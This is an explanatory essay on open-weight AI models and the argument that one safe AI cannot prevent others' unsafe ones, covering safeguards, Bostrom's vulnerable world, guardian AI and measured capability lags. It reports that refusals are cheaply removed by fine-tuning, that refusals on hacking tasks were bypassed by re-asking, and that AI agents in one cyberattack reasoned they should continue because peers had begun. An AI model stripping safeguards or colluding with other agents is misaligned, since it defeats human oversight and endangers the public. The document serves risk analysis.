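# Can safe AI be built if others build unsafe AI? Open-weight models and the management of their risks

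## What changes when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, post their models' weights on public websites.

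Even if one developer makes its AI system safe, someone else can still build an unsafe one. If the safe system's weights are public, that person may not need to build a model from scratch, because they can modify a copy of the safe one.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. Software converts text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same throughout. The largest open-weight models have trillions of them.

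Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After trillions of words, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, history, chemistry and programming. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples and tasks so that it follows instructions and, through refusal training, declines harmful requests.

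Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, for example. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that option, and on the developer's terms.

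The common label "open source" usually overstates how open downloadable models are. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline. They treat openness as a matter of degree. Someone with only the weights can run and change a model but has to guess what went into it. "We might not know what's in there," the computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

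Licences differ too. The Beijing company Moonshot AI licenses its Kimi K3 model for people to use, modify and redistribute for free, but a business that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement. Stricter definitions of open source don't allow this condition.

### Which controls survive a download

The developer of a closed model has six main ways to limit the harm the model does. It can train the model to refuse, put filters around it, monitor how people use it, ban those who abuse it, update it when someone finds a flaw, and withdraw it. The developer can combine several of these. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are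 more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Refusal training is the only one of the six that comes with the download, because it is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and some people weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect.

Filters are separate programs that run on the developer's servers and check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. A copy of the model running elsewhere may not have them, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone can trivially disable it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It still helps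 against accidents and unsophisticated users, and other companies can build it into their products.

The developer can no longer monitor conversations with the model, because they take place on machines it cannot see. It therefore cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident back to a user. It can still gather indirect evidence by studying abuse of comparable hosted models and examining the altered versions that people post in public, but Tse and colleagues concede that this does not make up for the lost monitoring.

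Developers also can't ban people who run released weights on their own or rented hardware. Moonshot can close an account on its own service, but it can't cut off a stranger who runs Kimi in a rented data centre. Kimi does come with a licence, as does Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which also has an acceptable-use policy. A licence gives a company grounds to sue a firm that breaks it, but is unlikely to deter an extortion gang.

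Once a model's weights are released, its users can choose whether to update. A closed developer can repair a flaw for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. This worries Tse and colleagues partly because so many products are built on a few base models that one uncorrected flaw can cause trouble in many places.

Companies that host open-weight models can restore filters, monitoring and bans, so their service may look much like a closed one to customers. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

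Tse and colleagues note that people have also misused closed models through the ordinary user interface, and that the fine-tuning services some developers of these models sell can override a model's safeguards. In both cases, though, the developer can still respond.

### Why release runs one way

The developer of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but it can never withdraw them afterwards. People and companies all over the world will have copies, which remain even if the developer deletes the original, and the licence usually allows them to pass those copies on.

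After the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

Taking a model down still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow the spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one. Replacement should work fairly well on ordinary users, who want whichever model is best, but it will work badly on someone who wants the old version because of what was wrong with it.

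A developer therefore has a reason to offer a model as a hosted service first, when it can still act on what it learns before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the hosted service in July and promised the weights by the 27th of that month. The company said it needed the time to settle technical details with hosting partners. Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that the company spent the time on safety evaluation and hardening. Two weeks is a short time to find out what a model can do, and a developer that discovers a problem later will already have released the weights.

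### What open weights are good for

Privacy is probably the benefit that businesses feel most directly. A company that uses an outside AI provider has to trust it with the code and documents it sends. Amazon is selling Ergo partly on the grounds that a firm running the model on its own servers keeps its data in-house, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Running a model locally also helps in places with no reliable internet connection.

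Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper than closed ones, and their developers undercut each other. K3 launched at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output on Moonshot's own service. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, launched three months later at $2 and $10, and Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo. Developers that give their weights away can still earn money by selling subscriptions and hosted access, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American.

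Some research requires a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside a model, need to read its internal activity directly, which ordinary hosted services don't allow. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims using the same tools an attacker would use. Released weights also help scientists repeat experiments, because a developer can change or retire a hosted model without notice but can't alter or recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

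Releasing a model's weights also lets others adapt it. Business Today observed that Amazon's announcement of Ergo mentioned no Indian language, and it advised teams that work in one to test the model before relying on it. If the model does badly, a team in Delhi can fine-tune it without asking Amazon. Tse and colleagues treat this as part of a broader spread of power, in which more countries and companies can build on advanced AI and have a say in how it develops, and fewer have to depend on a handful of firms.

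In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies agreed the risks were real but argued, among other things, that the models help defenders and make flaws easier to find and fix. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News.

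Some of these benefits depend more on unrestricted download than others. Tse and colleagues, who broadly favor open release, think that staged release and controlled access for approved users can preserve many of them. That seems right for outside scrutiny, where a few dozen vetted research groups might do most of the useful work, but less so for adaptation, because nobody can predict who will have a good use for a model.

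### The models of late 2026, and what it takes to run them

Chinese companies dominate the field. Many of them began by building on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, and then outgrew it. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), the rest of the world noticed when DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek has since released V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters. Developers around the world also use Alibaba's Qwen.

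Moonshot's models are larger. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro is about the same size, and its weights came out in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot said at K3's launch that the model trailed the best closed models.

Outside China, the French company Mistral has Large 4, and Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that Ron Diamant, an Amazon vice president, said the company had seen a gap in the market for an open-weight model from an American firm of its reputation.

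Anyone can download these models, but few people own a machine that can run the big ones. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of that. K3 is a "mixture of experts", with 896 blocks of weights in its expert layers, of which it uses 16 for any one token. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed in the same way, because the next token may need a different 16.

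The vLLM project, which develops a program for running language models, reports in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that K3 barely fits on a single Nvidia DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips to run it efficiently.

Tse and colleagues think the hardware requirements keep the largest models away from people who would misuse them to some extent, and that at the frontier (the level of the most capable models available) the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Rental weakens this barrier, because a group that wants to run K3 does not have to own the chips. The cloud company Hyperstack has published a guide to setting the model up, based on its own cluster of four servers. The cost probably still puts off most hobbyists, but it is less likely to stop a company, a university department or a criminal group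 with some money. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes more hardware and skill than running it, but only one team has to manage it because, as Tse and colleagues say, a capable group can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everybody else.

### Misuse and loss of control

Arguments about open weights often concern two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by having it write malicious software. In loss of control, the system itself acts harmfully against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Moonshot AI lists a related but very mild problem among K3's limitations. When instructions are ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and the company advises users to set explicit limits.

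Releasing a model's weights clearly matters for misuse, because the people its safeguards were meant to stop can now remove them. The effect of release on loss of control is much less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see "no substantial evidence" that release increases this risk, and say they will add it if evidence appears. By contrast, Exame reports that DeepSeek's new policy on releasing weights includes loss of human control among four risk areas to assess before making a model available for download.

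There is a case for DeepSeek's caution even without direct evidence, because a developer could not correct or shut down downloaded copies of a model that began to act against its operators' wishes. But the people running those copies would want them stopped. Operators who fear losing control of a model also have every reason to keep its safeguards, which someone intent on misuse would want to remove. Such operators would most likely lose the safeguards through carelessness or ordinary fine-tuning.

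## Why does building one safe AI not prevent an unsafe one?

In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight illustrates the worry about other people's unsafe AI with a short story. A smart, careful person successfully builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. Someone else sees how useful it is and decides to build one too, but does so carelessly, and the second AI kills everybody.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

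1. Powerful AI is dangerous unless its developer takes special care.
2. A careful enough developer can make it safe.
3. As time passes, more and more developers become able to build powerful AI.
4. At least one of them will not take enough care.
5. One dangerous system can cause a catastrophe even if safe systems exist elsewhere.
6. Therefore a developer that makes its own AI safe has not prevented the catastrophe.

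Dynomight assumes, without arguing for them, the first two premises, that powerful AI would not be harmless by default and that safe AI is possible. Anyone who rejects the first can reject the argument. If the second is false, the problem is worse than the one discussed here, because nobody could build a safe AI at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that an AI that is safe because it is weak does not stop another laboratory, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. If all you need is an object that does nothing dangerous, he wrote, "you could try a sponge", but a sponge would not stop the other laboratory either. Even if someone stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year after Facebook would have.

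The argument assumes that more developers will become able to build powerful AI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He thinks that if all the big developers agreed to hold back, this would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

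### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument, for any technology, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

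Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which physicists found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, governments could close the physics departments and confiscate the glass, but the secret would get out, and a few people would use it out of hatred or greed, or just to see what happened.

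Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

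Bostrom says that if people could easily make bombs from materials like glass and batteries, one actor's extra caution would do basically nothing to protect everyone else, because others could still make them. Caution helps more when the danger is an accident that nobody foresees or wants, but only if less cautious people don't rush ahead with the same technology.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, AI may not be a black ball. The bomb example also involves less harm from each use of the technology than the AI argument does. No single bomb would end civilisation, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city, and the total would be devastating. A technology can therefore be a black ball if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.

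### The least cautious developer decides

The fourth premise, that someone will not take enough care, holds even if nobody is foolish or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning people will act too often if any one of them can act alone.

Their model has *N* agents who are all considering the same action. Its true value to the world is *V*, which nobody knows. Each agent makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the action is in fact harmful, so that *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is

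P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates would be a good guide, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead.

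Releasing an AI model's weights fits this theoretical model well, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can reverse it. Suppose twenty developers each have a similar AI model, and publishing any one of them would do a little more harm than good. Even if nineteen decide against it, the weights will still come out if the twentieth publishes. Real developers read each other's safety reports, which should correct some errors, but they also gain money and reputation from releases, which adds a bias toward publishing that the theoretical model leaves out.

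The model does not show that any particular release is harmful. If the action is good, the same mechanism helps, because somebody will take it even if a few agents are too timid.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under one set of assumptions, an agent who knows that three others could also act should proceed only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines the following year.

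One objection to deferring to peers is that much progress has come from people who ignored them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that when people were more deferential, the unilateralist's curse may have offset excessive caution. Supporters of open release could fairly argue that this still applies to AI companies because they are too secretive to begin with. The curse can also undermine restraint, because one developer can block an agreement that needs every developer to join.

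### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If 20 developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all of them would get through a year safely would be 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe that year would be 18.2%.

| Case | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
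|---|---|---|
| All 20 developers at 1% | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| One becomes perfectly safe | 17.4% | 85.2% |
| A shared method halves everyone's risk | 9.5% | 63.3% |

If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the yearly risk falls by less than one percentage point, whereas a mediocre safety method used by all twenty developers lowers it by almost nine percentage points. Ten of the twenty would have to become perfectly safe to lower the risk by about as much. This is a good reason for a safety-minded developer to publish its safety methods, even if it keeps its weights private.

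The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when developers use similar methods and train on similar data. If failures were perfectly correlated, so that each year either every developer failed or none did, the total risk would be 1%. Making one developer safe would not reduce that risk, because the other 19 would still fail together. Failures can also spread from one system to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a cyberattack in which AI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. The foundation cautions that the strength of this effect is unclear, because the agents that found their shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

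Developers also differ in how capable and how careful they are. Suppose one of the 20 has a 10% yearly risk and the other 19 have 0.1% each, for a combined risk of 11.7%. Making the riskiest developer safe cuts the total to 1.9%, while making one of the others safe cuts it only to 11.6%. Today only a few companies can train a frontier model, so what one of them does may matter far more than the even split suggests. But the developer most likely to make its AI safe was probably fairly careful already.

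Dropping the assumption that one failure is enough changes the risk most. If the world can absorb one serious failure in a year but not two, the risk in the original example falls from 18.2% to 1.7%. Dynomight considers how a society might become this robust. If Americans were spread evenly across the continental United States, the country's most powerful warhead would heavily damage an area containing about 1,200 people. Manhattan is about 670 times as densely populated. Dispersal might therefore work against bombs, though it would mean having no cities. But Dynomight doubts that it would work against an opponent much cleverer than we are. If people split into isolated groups to stop a virus, the AI could make one that birds carry.

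### Will safe methods spread because they are useful?

Developers copy what works, so if a safety method also makes a product better, rivals will adopt it even if no law or treaty requires it, and everyone's risk will fall.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes safety as one more capability of an AI system, which people will pay for as they use AI in more critical work. Commercial aviation became safer this way, and now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and Barak does not expect us to have that long with AI. Even known fixes spread slowly. Researchers had found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is intact, by 1996, and practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems were still using it as late as 2020.

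How widely a safety method spreads will depend largely on how much it reduces an AI's capability. Dynomight argues that the most effective safe AI can at best match the most effective AI overall, because safe AIs are a subset of all possible AIs.

Real developers never find the best possible AI, though, and in practice a safer AI is often more useful too. An agent that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and a bad product. Training a model to follow instructions, report honestly what it has done and ignore malicious text on a web page should help it sell.

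Other safety measures do have drawbacks. An agent that waits for a person to approve each step works more slowly, and one without internet access can do less. Testing delays a launch. Monitoring uses chips that could be serving customers, and Barak thinks developers may use more computation to monitor AI systems than to run them. And if a safety method is known to work only up to some level of ability, a careful developer has to stop at that level while a careless one goes on.

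Whether a safety method spreads also depends on whom it protects. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't leak its customers' accounts. It has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help design a virus, because it has no use for that help in the first place. Someone who does want the virus would pay to have the refusal removed. So markets should do fairly well at spreading methods that protect users, and much worse at spreading those that protect everybody else.

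### Can the first safe developer stay ahead?

A careful developer might get so far ahead that careless ones no longer matter, but nuclear history offers only limited support for this hope. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. Still, more than 70 years later, only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because the fissile material they require is so hard to make. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, whose supply governments can try to control.

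A lead in AI might widen if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, because the leader's better system would produce the next improvement sooner. But a developer loses a six-month lead if it uses those six months to test its system carefully.

Even if a safe developer is in the lead, a careless one can cause a catastrophe without catching up. It only needs a system capable enough to do so, and that level doesn't rise as the leader advances. If anything, the leader's published research makes it easier to reach. A lead therefore protects people only if the leader uses it, for example, to finish a safety method and give it to its rivals, strengthen the world's defences, or stop the rivals.

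### A safe AI as guardian

The most ambitious plan is to build a safe AI that also protects everyone from dangerous ones. Dynomight points out that the usual ways of making an AI safe would make it bad at this job.

If a developer makes an AI safe by limiting its capabilities, a system without such limits can outwit it. Some researchers would prefer a "genie", which carries out orders but pursues no goals independently. However, a genie would be waiting for instructions while its opponent acted. Dynomight remarks that an "oracle", which only answers questions, couldn't even beat an agent at the video game StarCraft. An AI sealed off from the outside world cannot stop another one from stealing nuclear launch codes.

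A guardian AI that could defeat an unsafe one would need wide powers. Dynomight imagines giving it control of the weapons systems, a way to monitor the world for new diseases and permission to release a counter-virus without asking. With those powers, a mistake in building the guardian could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky argues that while only one or a few developers have powerful AI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal" act, meaning one large enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe AI. His placeholder example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning every AI chip in the world. He holds that no act is both weak enough for a harmless AI to perform and strong enough to work. His main evidence is that people have looked for such an act and found none. This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a single modest act, but it leaves open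 whether several modest measures could be enough together.

The law would also restrict a guardian. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), an analysis of whether defensive AI could hold off a hostile one, notes that a guardian's owners are answerable for what it does. The guardian therefore could not break into a rival's servers or seize its chips, whereas the hostile AI could steal money, hack computers and pay people to help. The guardian would have some advantages, including lawful funding, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A police force or an army could give it more freedom to act, but police may have no legal grounds to stop someone from building a dangerous AI until that AI acts.

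People might also not trust a guardian AI enough to let it do its work. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists this among the reasons good systems could fail to stop bad ones, along with a shortage of resources and the attacker's advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures would be likely to work.

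In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects the first such systems to obey their owners, but doubts that the owners would dare to use one against every rival, because sabotaging other countries' AI projects could start a nuclear war. A commenter objected that if the first attacker would win, as Herd also expects, then a protective first strike should be feasible too. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both attack and protection, but replied that decent people would hesitate longer, so the worst actor might strike first.

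A guardian that succeeded would concentrate power more than any government has. To stop anyone from building an unsafe AI, it would have to know what people everywhere were doing with computers and be able to make them stop. In Bostrom's sketch of complete surveillance, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs watch the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because he takes them to be well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor.

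If a company controlled the guardian, nobody would have elected the people in charge. If one government controlled it, other governments would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. An international body would have a better claim to control it, but states would have to set up that body before the guardian existed and agree on who could give the guardian orders. The plan replaces the risk from many careless developers with the risk from one system and whoever directs it. That could be a good trade if people were very sure they could trust both, but it is hard to see how they could be that sure.

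### Can many safe systems outweigh a few unsafe ones?

Protection from unsafe AI does not require a single guardian system if safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones and have far more resources. The best-known version of this idea is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use it first.

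Suppose people with aligned AI systems (ones that do what their users want) control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. These people could split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and have every group copy the unaligned AI's strategy for gaining influence. On average, they should end up with 99% of the influence. They could do better by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down. Both strategies require aligned systems that are as good at gaining influence as the unaligned one, so safety research still has to succeed and produce methods cheap enough for most people to use.

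Barak makes a similar case with North Korea. The country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, which might have let it rule the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other states have far more power. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. If intelligence multiplies what both attackers and defenders can do, and defenders have much more of it, the present balance should hold. Barak also thinks the difficulty of very large attacks grows faster than their size. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

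This is the most hopeful of the replies, and it does not put anyone in charge of the world. However, copying a strategy works for gaining influence but not for preventing destruction. Someone who owned 99% of the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example could not use them to protect a city from the remaining 1%. Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis partly because Barak expects aligned systems to discover a dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare, but this warning would help only if a defence were possible. Barak also cites the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that governments can act fast and impose harsh restrictions, but by the time they did, the virus had already spread to much of the world.

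Disease also fits Barak's point about large attacks poorly, because a pathogen spreads by itself, so killing a thousand times as many people need not take a thousand times the effort. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Even if the vast majority of AI systems were well-behaved, they would have trouble preventing those deaths unless they could find the five people or stop the disease.

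*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the problem with what it calls the single domain theorem. If attackers can win in just one field, and winning there is enough to take over, good defences in every other field will not prevent a takeover. This follows almost directly from the wording, so Barak and the pessimists disagree about whether such a field exists. That depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The answer probably differs between cybersecurity and biology, and depends on the practical defences in each.

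Herd adds that the danger depends on how many people control powerful AI systems, because each has a reason to strike before someone else does, and anyone who can secretly improve an AI may be able to strike without warning. Herd argues that a handful of governments could coexist this way for a while, as nuclear powers have, but that the risk grows with each additional one. This argument assumes that a hidden AI could improve itself very quickly and that the first strike would be decisive. If either assumption is wrong, having more participants could make the world safer, because no single one could overpower the rest.

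Safe systems also have to remain the majority. People may hand resources to an unaligned system because it seems helpful at the time, or may give less weight to the distant future than it does. And if most of the "safe" systems share a hidden flaw, the 99% majority could itself be unsafe.

### Which premises apply to released weights?

Dynomight and Yudkowsky's version of the argument is about loss of control. It starts from the premise that powerful AI is dangerous unless its developer takes special care. The risk of misuse does not depend on that premise.

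The rest of the argument also applies to misuse, in some places more strongly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of people who could cause harm depends on how many can run or rent a powerful model, rather than how many can train one. With so many people, somebody will almost certainly use the model badly. Bostrom explains why persuading or deterring some of them would not help much. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so nobody knows how few attackers it would take to cause mass destruction. Under plausible assumptions, halving the number of people willing to cause it might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

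Open weights weaken the premise that a careful developer can make its AI safe, because someone else can train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The second system in Dynomight's story can then be an altered version of the first.

The premise that one dangerous system is enough is the hardest to apply to the misuse of open-weight models. An AI that has escaped human control might keep copying itself and acquiring resources, while a criminal with a modified model still has limited money, skill and time, and can be arrested. The world can withstand a single failure for most kinds of misuse, and many more people will use the same model for defence than for attack. The main exception is a weapon that spreads by itself, which is why biology comes up so often in arguments about whether to release weights.

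## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. On some tests, though, the open models match the closed ones, and on others they trail by more than seven months.

The gap matters for misuse because, until open-weight models catch up, a dangerous new ability exists only in models whose developers can still control how people use them.

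### Turning test scores into months

To measure the capability lag, take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test, and count the time between the two releases. If the open model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the first date on which any closed model reached *S*, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one number. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are the time since closed models passed 51. How long open models would need to reach 60 is a separate question, and nobody can answer it until one gets there.

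The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, built from many more tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

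"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch redraws the test results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of redraws. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

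Epoch thinks even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and models that outsiders can't test don't appear in the index.

### The AI Security Institute's study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own tests of hacking ability, which are harder to tune for. In July 2026 it released its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which seemed likely to be the best open-weight models.

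Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption, or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

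AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model for hacking even then. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2 but not to V4-Pro, which trailed by more on this network.

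In internal tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found that they trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap had narrowed by two or three months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one Opus run on the network, an attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help if success is partly luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

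Safeguards barely got in the way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI simply asked again.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result outside cyber, so the study doesn't estimate the lag in biology, where a single release could do the most damage.

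### One model, five answers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 too, and published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Together with the estimates above, that makes five lags for the same model:

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
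| US cyber tests, combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All US tests, combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| "The Last Ones" network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

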